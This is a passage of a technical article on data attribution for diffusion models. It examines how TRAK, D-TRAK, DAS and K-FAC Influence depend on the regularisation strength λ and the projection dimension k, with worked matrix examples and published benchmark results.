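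In the three-image example with λ = 0, the weighted sum is 0.25 · (2, 0) + 0.25 · (2, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (1, 1). Many other weights, such as 0.5, 0 and 1, give the same sum, but TRAK's have the smallest sum of squares, so the two identical images get equal credit. At λ = 6, the penalty shrinks all the weights, and the sum is only (0.57, 0.14).

The full correction can also lower an image's score when its gradient is longer. If the third image's gradient were (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), its dot product with the picture would be ten times as large, but with λ = 0 its score would fall from 1 to 0.1, because a smaller weight on the longer vector produces the same sum. When no other image shares the direction, an image with a gradient of length g scores in proportion to g/(g² + λ). The score rises with g until g = √λ, then falls.

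This effect matters more for diffusion models than for classifiers. In a classifier, the weight 1 − pᵢ raises the score of an image that the model fits badly. The direct adaptation to diffusion models lacks this weight, and images that the model fits badly tend to have longer loss gradients φᵢ. If λ is too small, such an image can score low just because its gradient is long. This may be one reason the diffusion versions need substantial regularisation, although nobody seems to have tested it.

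### Why the matrix may have no inverse

ΦᵀΦ is the sum of N matrices φᵢφᵢᵀ, one for each training image and each of rank one, so its rank is at most N, however large k is. With 5,000 images and k = 32,768, at least 27,768 directions have an eigenvalue of zero, and the matrix has no inverse. Adding any positive λ to the diagonal makes it invertible. The directions that had an eigenvalue of zero contribute nothing to the scores, because no training gradient has a component along them.

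Park and colleagues could leave λ out because they kept k below N. The TRAK software's documentation describes the projection as a useful regulariser because it limits the number of directions that the inverse can amplify, and the software sets λ to zero by default. Zheng and colleagues projected gradients to 32,768 dimensions, but four of their five datasets have only 5,000 to 12,500 images, so that default would fail on them.

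An inverse can exist and still be unreliable. Suppose the compressed gradients were pure Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction. According to random matrix theory, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ to the smallest would be about

((√N + √k) / (√N − √k))²

With k = 4,096, this ratio is about 3 for 50,000 images but about 400 for 5,000. With 5,000 images, the inverse would amplify some directions 400 times as much as others, although all are equally strong and the measured differences are due to chance. Real gradients are usually much less even, which widens the range further. Adding λ prevents the inverse from multiplying any direction by more than 1/λ.

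### When every training image explains only itself

Without regularisation, the formula breaks down in another way as k approaches N. To see this, treat each training image in turn as the picture to be explained. The scores form an N-by-N table, Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ. If k equals N and the training gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, Φ is a square matrix with an inverse, and

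Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ = ΦΦ⁻¹(Φᵀ)⁻¹Φᵀ = I

Each training image gets a score of 1 for itself and 0 for every other image, whatever the images show. This is because, when the gradients are independent, the fitting problem can reproduce φᵢ exactly only by giving φᵢ a weight of 1 and every other gradient a weight of 0. If k is larger than N, the scores approach these same values as λ approaches zero.

The average self-score rises gradually with k. It is k/N, like the average leverage, as long as k is at most N and the inverse exists. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is 0.08 at k = 4,096 and 0.66 at k = 32,768. For a set of 5,000 images, it is 0.82 at k = 4,096.

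For example, with N = k = 2, two training images might have the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in nearly the same direction (their cosine is 0.96). When the first image is the one being attributed, the unregularised formula still gives it a score of 1 and the second image 0. With λ = 7, the scores are 0.5 and 0.375, which reflect the similarity.

The same instability affects generated pictures, although they can't be attributed to themselves because they aren't in the training set. If a generated picture's gradient is (3, 5), its dot products with the two training gradients are 29 and 27. With λ = 0 the scores are 1.57 and −0.43, so the second image appears to have harmed the picture. The negative weight is needed to reproduce the small part of (3, 5) that lies outside the direction the two images share. In a diffusion model, much of that part could come from the random choice of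 noise draws. With λ = 7 the scores are 0.625 and 0.375.

### The N-by-N form

There is an equivalent formula that inverts an N-by-N matrix. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)

since each equals ΦᵀΦΦᵀ + λΦᵀ. Moving the two matrices in brackets to opposite sides gives all N scores at once:

a(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀ = φ(x)ᵀ Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix ΦΦᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of compressed training gradients. Both forms give the same scores for any positive λ, so one can use the form with the smaller matrix.

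The N-by-N form takes less memory and computation when there are fewer images than dimensions. With 5,000 images and k = 32,768, ΦΦᵀ has 25 million entries and takes 100 megabytes at 32 bits each, compared with 4.3 gigabytes for ΦᵀΦ. Inverting ΦΦᵀ also takes about 280 times fewer operations. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the N-by-N matrix would take 10 gigabytes, so the k-by-k form is better. With 100 million images, ΦΦᵀ would take 40 petabytes.

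The TRAK software always inverts the k-by-k matrix. This wastes memory on small datasets but hardly affects the total running time, because computing the gradients takes far longer.

The N-by-N form also shows that the scores depend on the gradients only through their dot products. For a small dataset, a researcher could therefore compute the dot products from the full gradients and use the result to measure how much accuracy the projection loses.

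### What a given value of λ means

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, which depend on the sizes of the dataset and the projection. TRAK sums φᵢφᵢᵀ over the training images without dividing by N, so ten times as many similar images make the large eigenvalues about ten times as large.

An unscaled projection P multiplies dot products by k on average, so every entry of ΦΦᵀ grows in proportion to k. The entries of ΦᵀΦ do not, because each involves only two columns of P, but ΦᵀΦ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ΦΦᵀ, and these grow with k as long as the projection preserves the dot products well. Raising k from 4,096 to 32,768 without changing λ therefore makes the regularisation about eight times weaker.

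Dividing λ by kN removes the factors of k and N from its scale. If G is the table of uncompressed gradients, then ΦΦᵀ ≈ k · GGᵀ, so using λ has roughly the same effect as adding λ/k to the diagonal of GGᵀ. Dividing by N as well makes the value comparable with the eigenvalues of the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training images.

This conversion is valid only if nothing else rescales the gradients. The TRAK library's projection code does not divide by √k, and its scoring code does not divide by N. But the library's main class, which runs the whole procedure, divides each compressed gradient by √d before storing it. This makes ΦᵀΦ smaller by a factor of d, so a λ entered there converts to λd/(kN). For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, which has 35.7 million parameters, setting λ = 1 in the library has the same effect as setting λ = 35.7 million in the formula.

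Zheng and colleagues describe an unscaled Gaussian matrix and mention the library only for projecting the gradients, so their values should convert as λ/(kN) unless their scripts apply further scaling.

The appropriate value of λ also depends on the quantity being differentiated. If one program defines the simple loss as the sum of the squared errors over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and another uses their mean, the gradients differ by a factor of 3,072 and the equivalent values of λ by its square, about 9.4 million. Even in normalised units, two values of λ are comparable only if the gradients have similar lengths.

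Copying λ from one study to another can therefore change the method. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used D-TRAK as a baseline for a different task, attributing properties of a whole model, such as the quality or diversity of its images, to the people who supplied the data. It took λ = 0.5 from Zheng and colleagues for all three datasets.

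| Dataset | N | k | λ/(kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 4,096 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 895 | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ArtBench (Post-Impressionist paintings) | 5,000 | 32,768 | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The normalised strength varies by a factor of more than five. The three models also have different architectures and numbers of trained parameters, so their gradients probably differ in length. On half-size subsets, D-TRAK's LDS was about 11 per cent for the first and third datasets and −27 per cent for the faces. These results are probably poor mainly because D-TRAK explains single pictures and not whole models, but an unsuitable λ may have made them worse.

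Two more details can mislead anyone comparing papers with code. Park and colleagues use λ for the threshold that shrinks small scores to zero, which is unrelated to the inverse. The TRAK software divides the inverse matrix by the average absolute size of its entries so that the numbers fit into 16 bits. With one model, this multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but they no longer estimate the size of any effect. With several models, each has its own factor, which changes how much each model counts in the average.

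### The search for λ on CIFAR-2

In their first experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that they had to add λ to get good LDS values. They then tried 27 values from 0.01 to 5 million on CIFAR-2, following the pattern 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, with k = 32,768 and with 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps. They also varied λ on CIFAR-10, at k = 4,096 and k = 32,768. They report that the choice of λ significantly affected performance.

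They were surprised to need relatively large values, since λ is traditionally close to zero, and suggest that this is because TRAK does not divide the matrix by N. On CIFAR-2, this makes the required λ 5,000 times larger, and the unscaled projection makes it another 32,768 times larger. After dividing by both factors, the search ran from about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.03, so even the largest value, 5 million, is not extreme.

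Zheng and colleagues tuned λ on the same benchmark they reported, so every TRAK and D-TRAK result from their study is the best across the values of λ they tried.

Some of the advantage from picking the best λ is luck, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, but this part is small. The standard error of the CIFAR-2 results with 100 timesteps is about 0.4 percentage points. If all 27 values of λ were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest would add about 0.8 points on average. The real figure should be lower, because neighbouring values of λ give nearly the same scores and all are tested against the same retrained models. D-TRAK's lead over TRAK on CIFAR-2 is 9.8 points, which is far too large to be explained by this effect, and the same values of λ were available to both methods.

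The larger problem is that users normally have no retrained models to tune λ on. The published figures come from a well-chosen λ, and a user who guesses may do much worse. On CIFAR-2, setting λ far too high would lower TRAK's score from 15.87 per cent to near the plain dot product's 4.03. Tuning also favours TRAK and D-TRAK over baselines that have no λ to tune, such as pixel similarity, which scored 5.44 per cent on the same pictures.

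Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing λ by inspecting the attributions or running a smaller LDS benchmark. Judging by eye is unreliable, as Park and colleagues warned. A smaller benchmark is a better guide, but the user must rescale the λ it selects when N and k change. If λ = 100 works best for 1,000 images at k = 4,096, the same normalised strength for 50,000 images at k = 32,768 is λ = 40,000. This value is only a starting point, because the best normalised strength may also depend on k and N.

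Researchers who already have a full benchmark could avoid the problem with almost no extra computation. With models retrained on 64 subsets, for example, they could choose λ using 32 subsets and report the LDS on the other 32. The estimate would be noisier, but the choice of λ would no longer inflate it.

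## How attribution quality changes with the number of dimensions: measurements

As k grows, the dot products of the compressed gradients get closer to those of the full gradients, which should improve attributions. On diffusion models, attributions do improve with k and then level off. On classifiers, the LDS can fall again when k becomes too large.

### A peak for classifiers and a plateau for diffusion models

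Park and colleagues varied k for classifiers that tell cats from dogs, averaging the scores over 10 to 100 models and using no λ. The LDS rose with k up to a point and then declined. It peaked at a larger k when they averaged more models. Two of their tests on CIFAR-10, both with 100 models, fit the rising part of this pattern. The LDS was 0.308 at k = 1,000 and 0.355 at k = 4,000, although the length of training may also have differed.

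Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on a diffusion model trained on their version of CIFAR-2, with 10 and with 100 timesteps. For both TRAK and D-TRAK, the LDS rose with k and then gradually levelled off. Lin and colleagues found the same for D-TRAK and DAS. Both teams then chose k = 32,768 for their main experiments.

The two findings are harder to reconcile because Zheng and colleagues attributed pictures with a single model. In the classifier experiments, averaging fewer models moved the peak to a smaller k, so the peak should have come earliest with a single model. Yet on the diffusion model, the LDS was higher at k = 32,768 than at k = 4,096 for both methods.

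The experiments differed in model type, images and regularisation. The diffusion experiments used λ, and the classifier experiments did not.

### Regularisation as the explanation

Park and colleagues suggested that a small k has a regularising effect, which competes with the benefit of the more accurate dot products that a larger k gives. They compared TRAK to compressed linear regression, which fits a regression to randomly projected inputs. With fewer dimensions, the regression is less able to fit noise.

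Without λ, the inverse becomes unstable as k approaches N. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so N is at most 10,000 for a set of cats and dogs, and a k of several thousand is already a large fraction of N. If λ keeps the inverse stable, k can grow without harming attribution quality.

This would also explain why the peak moves when more models contribute. Each model has its own gradients and its own P, so the noise that the inverse amplifies differs between models and partly cancels in the average. With 100 models, TRAK can therefore tolerate noisier individual scores to get more accurate dot products. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

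The most direct evidence comes from *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which varied k and λ together. The paper studied six attribution methods, including TRAK and LoGra, on a small network for handwritten digits, an image classifier for CIFAR-2 and the language model GPT-2. Each LDS was computed from 50 retrained models.

At a high dimension such as k = 8,192, TRAK performed poorly when the regularisation strength λ was small, but with a tuned λ it achieved a better LDS than at lower dimensions. TRAK and LoGra both became more sensitive to λ as k increased. Wang and colleagues conclude that LDS fell in the original experiments because λ was not tuned enough.

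This is strong evidence for classifiers, because λ alone determined whether the same method on the same models did well or badly at high k. For diffusion models, the evidence is indirect. Zheng and colleagues needed λ to get good results, and with λ they saw no decline. A direct test would repeat their measurements on CIFAR-2 with λ close to zero. If the explanation is right, the LDS should peak well below k = 5,000, the number of training images.

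### What eight times as many dimensions add

On CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues tested TRAK and D-TRAK at two dimensions, k = 4,096 and k = 32,768, and Lin and colleagues tested DAS at the same two. The table gives their published LDS, in per cent, on generated images with one model.

| Method | Timesteps | k = 4,096 | k = 32,768 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 | 5.14 | 5.78 | 0.64 |
| TRAK | 100 | 12.05 | 15.87 | 3.82 |
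| D-TRAK | 10 | 16.20 | 18.82 | 2.62 |
| D-TRAK | 100 | 22.62 | 25.67 | 3.05 |
| DAS | 10 | 20.01 | 20.88 | 0.87 |
| DAS | 100 | 29.58 | 30.68 | 1.10 |

The LDS rises in every case, but by very different amounts. TRAK's score increases by almost nothing with 10 timesteps and by about a third with 100. The results are similar for real photographs that the model had not seen in training, where TRAK's LDS rises from 10.66 to 11.42 with 10 timesteps and from 19.50 to 23.59 with 100.

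One likely reason is that the loss gradient is very noisy when it averages only 10 timesteps. A larger k preserves this gradient more accurately but doesn't remove its noise. Suppose the choice of timesteps and noise draws adds an error with variance 9 to a score, and the projection adds an independent error with variance 1. Using eight times as many dimensions cuts the projection variance to 0.125, so the total variance falls from 10 to 9.125, or by about 9 per cent. If averaging more timesteps first reduces the gradient variance from 9 to 0.9, the same increase in k lowers the total from 1.9 to 1.025, or by about 46 per cent.

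D-TRAK fits this account, since its gradients seem to need less averaging and it gains nearly as much from a larger k with 10 timesteps as with 100. DAS fits less well, since it gains little from a larger k with either number of timesteps. It has the highest LDS at both dimensions and may already be close to its plateau at k = 4,096.

Whether to use extra computation for more dimensions or more timesteps therefore depends on the starting point. At k = 4,096, going from 10 to 100 timesteps raises TRAK's LDS by 6.91 points and D-TRAK's by 6.42, far more than the larger k does. Going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps adds 3.41 points for TRAK and 1.32 for D-TRAK. At 100 timesteps, the larger k adds more, 3.82 and 3.05 points respectively, and requires no extra gradients.

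The comparison between the two dimensions is fair only if λ suited both. Zheng and colleagues probably tuned λ at each dimension, since they report the highest LDS from their search. If they used one value for both, the regularisation was effectively eight times stronger at k = 4,096 than at the other dimension, and the gains in the table partly reflect how well that λ suited each dimension.

The published curves from the CIFAR-10 search over λ cover both dimensions. If the same normalised strength λ/(kN) is best at both, the curve for k = 32,768 should peak at a λ about eight times larger than the curve for the smaller k does, a shift of nearly three steps in the sequence of values tested.

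### Variation between random projections

Two runs with the same k use different random matrices and so give somewhat different scores. The error bars in Zheng and colleagues' tables come from resampling the subsets used for retraining, so they do not include this variation.

Their results give a rough indication of its size. They appear to have measured one configuration twice, once in the main comparison and once when they tested how to divide 100 gradients between timesteps and noise draws. Both times they used 100 evenly spaced timesteps with one noise draw each, and their default k was 32,768.

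| Method and pictures | Main comparison | Test of timesteps and noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, generated | 15.87 | 16.13 |
| D-TRAK, generated | 25.67 | 26.02 |
| TRAK, real | 23.59 | 24.00 |
| D-TRAK, real | 33.74 | 34.24 |

The differences range from 0.26 to 0.50 points. They could come from the projection, the noise draws or a slightly different λ, so the projection alone probably accounts for only part of them. A gain of three or four points from a larger k is well beyond this variation. TRAK's gain of 0.64 points with 10 timesteps is only slightly more than the largest difference, and the noisier gradients in that setting should make repeated runs differ more.

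A user can measure the variation caused by the random projection without computing more gradients. The columns of a dense random matrix are independent, so any 4,096 of the 32,768 numbers in a compressed gradient form a valid projection with k = 4,096. One run at k = 32,768 therefore contains eight independent projections of that size. Comparing their scores shows how much the ranking depends on chance, and comparing each with the full result shows what the additional dimensions change. Dividing λ by eight for the smaller projections keeps the normalised strength the same.

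Scores can agree across projections and still be inaccurate. For example, a very large λ reduces TRAK to a plain dot product, which can rank training images consistently but predict the results of retraining poorly.

### Choosing λ without retraining

Users without retrained models need another way to choose λ. Wang and colleagues found that the best settings depended on the dataset and the model, and that small changes could have a large effect. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

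They propose a method that uses only the trained model and its gradients. They first analyse how the LDS depends on the regularisation strength λ, replacing the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation over all possible subsets because it is easier to differentiate. Under several technical assumptions, they show that this correlation usually increases as λ rises from zero, so some regularisation is usually better than none. In their experiments, the LDS typically rose to a single peak and then fell as λ increased.

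Next, they derive a condition under which a further increase in λ still helps. One side of the condition depends on retrained models, but the other does not. In terms of the eigenvalues sⱼ of ΦᵀΦ, and the squared components cⱼ of the test picture's compressed gradient along the eigenvectors, the side that needs no retraining is

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ · t₃), where tₙ = sum over j of cⱼsⱼ / (sⱼ + λ)ⁿ

ξ measures how evenly the inverse scales the directions. TRAK multiplies each direction by 1/(sⱼ + λ), and ξ is the mean of these multipliers divided by their root mean square, both weighted by cⱼsⱼ/(sⱼ + λ). ξ is close to 1 when λ is very large, because the multipliers are then nearly equal, and close to 0 when λ is small and a few weak directions have very large multipliers.

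For example, suppose there are two directions with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1, and the picture's gradient has components 10 and 1 along them.

| λ | Weak direction's multiplier relative to the strong one's | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 92 | 0.37 |
| 13.5 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 49 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.99 |

The procedure computes ξ for a set of test pictures at each candidate λ, averages it over the pictures, and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5. In this example, that λ is about 13.5, well above the weak eigenvalue and far below the strong one. The inverse still gives more weight to the rare direction, but no longer by a factor of 1,000.

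The threshold of 0.5 is an empirical choice. In the derivation, the threshold is a quantity that requires retraining to compute, and Wang and colleagues replace it with a constant because this worked in all their experiments. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since ξ changes quickly around those values. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the LDS to rise, so the LDS may keep rising after the condition fails.

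The procedure for choosing λ was tested with TRAK and a closely related influence function in six settings, including logistic regression, a small network at k = 512 and k = 4,096, an image classifier for CIFAR-2, and a network that generates music. The chosen λ generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0, and in many cases it was close to the best. Setting λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed position in the ranking, such as the median, was less reliable, because no single position worked well across the settings.

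None of the six settings was a diffusion model. In one respect, the direct adaptation of TRAK to diffusion models fits the analysis better than the original TRAK does. The analysis assumes a matrix built from loss gradients, which the diffusion version uses, whereas the classifier version uses gradients of log(p/(1 − p)). D-TRAK fits less well because it differentiates neither the loss nor the output it has to predict. The formula for ξ can still be applied to D-TRAK, but there is less reason to trust the result.

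Computing ξ takes little extra work, because a single eigenvalue decomposition of ΦᵀΦ is enough for every candidate value of λ and every image. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves ξ unchanged if λ is rescaled to match, so differences in how programs scale P or the loss do not affect which regularisation the procedure selects.

### The dimensions used in diffusion studies

Most published experiments on diffusion models project gradients to 4,096 or 32,768 dimensions. The table compares these with the number of trained parameters, d, and the number of training images, N, for studies since 2023. A dash means that d is not given here.

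| Study | Dataset | d | N | k | k/d | k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first tests | CIFAR-2 | 35.7 million | 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.011% | 0.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-2 | 35.7 million | 5,000 | 32,768 | 0.092% | 6.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 50,000 | 32,768 | 0.092% | 0.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | CelebA | 118.8 million | 5,000 | 32,768 | 0.028% | 6.6 |
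| Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | ArtBench-2 | 25.5 million | 5,000 | 32,768 | 0.13% | 6.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | ArtBench-5 | 25.5 million | 12,500 | 32,768 | 0.13% | 2.6 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | 50,000 | 32,768 | – | 0.7 |
| *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors* | CIFAR-20 | – | 10,000 | 4,096 | – | 0.4 |
| *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors* | CelebA-HQ | – | 895 | 32,768 | – | 37 |
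| *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors* | ArtBench | – | 5,000 | 32,768 | – | 6.6 |

Researchers have used the same k = 32,768 for training sets that differ in size by a factor of more than 50, which suggests they chose it more by convention than by tuning. Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both justified it with tests on CIFAR-2, where k is more than six times N. Those tests are weaker evidence for CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images. The compressed gradients of its 50,000 images cannot all be linearly independent in 32,768 dimensions, so attribution quality may level off at a larger k.

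Fine-tuning sets are often even smaller than CIFAR-2. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* uses Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on 1,221 pictures from the Naruto series and on 600 synthetic pictures of Pokémon, styles and backgrounds. With sets this small, even k = 4,096 exceeds N, so TRAK needs λ.

### Choosing k and λ in practice

For a diffusion model of similar size, k = 32,768 is a reasonable starting point if the user also sets λ. A user with only 10 timesteps should add more before increasing k, particularly if the method differentiates the simple loss. With 100 timesteps, increasing k is probably a better use of extra computation.

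It is best to choose λ at the final value of k, from candidates that span many powers of ten. If retrained models are available, the user can choose the λ with the highest LDS. Otherwise, the λ for which ξ is closest to 0.5 is better supported than a value copied from another paper, although this criterion has yet to be tested on diffusion models.

To check whether k is large enough, the user can split each compressed gradient into two halves of 16,384 numbers and compute scores from each half. If the two sets of scores are nearly the same for the pictures of interest, doubling k again will probably change little. If they disagree about which training images matter most, the user can increase k or average over more models, each with its own projection.

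Doubling k affects each part of the computation differently. The table shows the requirements for the CIFAR-10 model with 50,000 training images, using a dense projection and 32 bits per number.

| k | Multiplications to project one image | Storage for all compressed gradients | Size of ΦᵀΦ | Work to invert it, relative to k = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.15 trillion | 0.8 GB | 0.07 GB | 1/512 |
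| 8,192 | 0.29 trillion | 1.6 GB | 0.27 GB | 1/64 |
| 16,384 | 0.58 trillion | 3.3 GB | 1.1 GB | 1/8 |
| 32,768 | 1.2 trillion | 6.6 GB | 4.3 GB | 1 |
| 65,536 | 2.3 trillion | 13 GB | 17 GB | 8 |

Each doubling of k, the number of dimensions, doubles the projection work and the storage, quadruples the size of the matrix, and multiplies the work of inverting it by eight. It also reduces the random error in the dot products by about 29 per cent. Over the three doublings from k = 4,096 to k = 32,768, LDS on CIFAR-2 with 100 timesteps rose by an average of about 1.3 points per doubling for TRAK, 1.0 for D-TRAK and 0.4 for DAS. The later doublings probably contributed less than the earlier ones, since the curves flatten.

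Total running time usually changes by much less than these factors. Zheng and colleagues estimate the time for one model as the number of timesteps multiplied by the time for one round of gradients, plus the time for one round of projections. A larger k increases only the projection time, while doubling the number of timesteps doubles the gradient time. The inversion took Mlodozeniec and colleagues less than a minute at k = 32,768, so eight times as much work would still take only minutes.

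Memory becomes the tighter limit when k exceeds 32,768. At k = 131,072, ΦᵀΦ alone would take 69 gigabytes, more than the 40 gigabytes on each of Zheng and colleagues' graphics processors. For CIFAR-10, the user can avoid this by switching to the N-by-N form of the inverse, whose matrix takes 10 gigabytes for any k.

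## How well the attributions predict retraining, and how other methods compare

Choosing k and λ well raises the LDS, which is based on changes in the model's loss. The removal test shows whether the picture itself changes. Zheng and colleagues ran it on three datasets of 5,000 images each and deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring images for each of 60 generated pictures. The table gives the median similarity and distance between the pictures generated before and after the deletion. Lower similarity and greater distance mean the picture changed more.

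| Dataset | CLIP similarity, TRAK | CLIP similarity, D-TRAK | Distance, TRAK | Distance, D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.943 | 0.881 | 5.90 | 8.97 |
| CelebA | 0.942 | 0.896 | 11.02 | 15.07 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.840 | 0.769 | 168.37 | 187.61 |

The ArtBench-2 distances are on a different scale, because they compare compressed encodings of the paintings instead of pixels.

D-TRAK's deletions changed the pictures more on all three datasets. As a control, Zheng and colleagues also deleted 1,000 images at random. They plot these results without stating the medians, but report that on CIFAR-2 and CelebA the pictures looked much the same afterwards. One CIFAR-2 picture of a car became a mixture of a car and a horse after D-TRAK's deletion, but was still a car after TRAK's and after the random one.

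Random deletion is a weak control here. CIFAR-2 has about 2,500 cars and 2,500 horses. If the 1,000 top-ranked training images for a generated car are all cars, deleting them leaves about 1,500 cars, whereas deleting 1,000 images at random leaves about 2,000 of each class. Part of the effect could therefore come from training on fewer cars, and deleting 1,000 random cars would be a fairer comparison.

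In the removal tests on intermediate images, D-TRAK with one model had a larger effect than Journey TRAK with eight. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity at step 400 was 0.927 for D-TRAK and 0.961 for Journey TRAK. At step 300, it was 0.899 and 0.939, respectively.

### Averaging models, and datamodels

Zheng and colleagues averaged scores over up to eight models, each trained on a random half of the data. The table gives the LDS, in per cent, for generated images with 100 timesteps.

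| Models | TRAK, CIFAR-2 | D-TRAK, CIFAR-2 | TRAK, ArtBench-2 | D-TRAK, ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.50 | 24.92 | 21.32 | 25.68 |
| 2 | 19.23 | 26.61 | 24.12 | 26.42 |
| 4 | 20.12 | 27.30 | 25.63 | 26.94 |
| 8 | 20.67 | 27.75 | 26.50 | 27.20 |

About half of the gain comes from the second model, but adding timesteps helps more than adding models. With 10 timesteps, averaging eight models raised TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 only from 6.91 to 7.13. That takes 80 gradients per image, while one model with 100 gradients reached 17.50. Each additional model also needs its own training run. The 10-timestep scores are probably low because ten timesteps cover too little of the range, since averaging would have reduced random errors that differed between models.

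Datamodels, which fit scores to the outputs of many retrained models, did worse than TRAK at the numbers of models tested. Their LDS on CIFAR-2 was 4.08, 6.08, 9.55 and 12.81 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 models, compared with 15.87 for TRAK computed from the original model alone. A simpler method subtracts the average loss of the models trained without an image from that of the models trained with it. It reached 12.97 on CIFAR-2 with 512 models, and 16.45 on ArtBench-2. The datamodels' LDS rose by about a third between 256 and 512 models, so datamodels might overtake TRAK with as many models as in the classifier experiments, which used up to 30,000.

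### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

The main alternative to random projection keeps the full gradients and simplifies the curvature matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues developed a version for diffusion models called K-FAC Influence. It approximates a different matrix than TRAK does and uses a different approximation method.

Both methods replace the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton matrix, but they treat different parts of the loss as linear in the parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the predicted noise as linear and keep the squared error as it is. Their matrix is

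average over images, t and ε of 2 · (∇ε_θ)ᵀ ∇ε_θ

TRAK's matrix, divided by N, is instead the average of ∇L(∇L)ᵀ over the training images. This is also a Gauss–Newton matrix, but deriving it requires treating e^(−L) as linear in the parameters. That is harder to justify, because the network and the loss together would have to behave linearly.

A model with one parameter and one pixel shows the difference between the two matrices. Suppose the true noise is 1.0, the network predicts 0.9, and the prediction rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter. The curvature of the loss is 2 × 2² = 8, which is what the first matrix gives. The gradient of the loss is 2 × (−0.1) × 2 = −0.4, so TRAK's matrix gives its square, 0.16. If the network predicted exactly 1.0, TRAK's value would fall to zero while the curvature stayed at 8. The ranking would not change if TRAK's matrix were off by the same factor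 in every direction, but it makes the loss look flattest where the network fits best.

Computing ∇ε_θ in full is impractical because it has 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead add fresh Gaussian noise to the network's own prediction, use the result as the target and compute the gradient of the loss. Averaging each gradient's outer product with itself over many noise samples gives the required matrix up to a constant factor, and each gradient needs only one backward pass.

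The matrix still has d² entries, so they apply Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which makes two simplifications. It ignores curvature between different layers, leaving one block per layer. Like LoGra, it then treats a layer's gradient as the product of the layer's input a and the derivatives b with respect to its output. K-FAC replaces the average of these products with a product of averages:

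block for one layer ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of bbᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole second matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have a million each. Inverting the small matrices separately gives the inverse of the whole block. The recommended version, EK-FAC, also corrects the eigenvalues.

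In this framework, an attribution method is defined by the output it differentiates, the training loss, the curvature matrix and how that matrix is approximated. TRAK uses the simple loss as both the output and the training loss, builds its matrix from products of loss gradients, and approximates it by random projection. D-TRAK replaces the loss with the squared norm, which amounts to setting the true noise to zero. This changes every entry in TRAK's matrix but would leave the other curvature matrix unchanged, because the true noise does not appear in it.

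Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared how well the methods predict the simple loss on generated pictures. The table gives the LDS in per cent at the best λ, with the LDS at a default λ from earlier recommendations in brackets. ArtBench here means the full set of 50,000 training paintings. The last column comes from retraining one model on each subset and using its loss as the prediction.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC Influence | One retrained model |
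|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10.3 (1.3) | 20.9 (0.1) | 26.7 (26.2) | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 (5.2) | 15.4 (0.9) | 22.6 (20.4) | 41.2 |
| ArtBench | 9.8 (7.5) | 13.8 (1.0) | 16.9 (16.0) | 21.3 |

K-FAC Influence leads on every dataset, and by far more when nobody tunes λ. D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK disappears at the default value.

The last column also shows how much the random seed limits the LDS. Even a model retrained on the right subset predicts the averaged outputs with a correlation of 50 per cent on CIFAR-2 and 21 per cent on ArtBench. K-FAC Influence reaches about half of retraining's correlation on CIFAR-2 and four-fifths on ArtBench. TRAK reaches about a fifth on CIFAR-2 and just under half on ArtBench.

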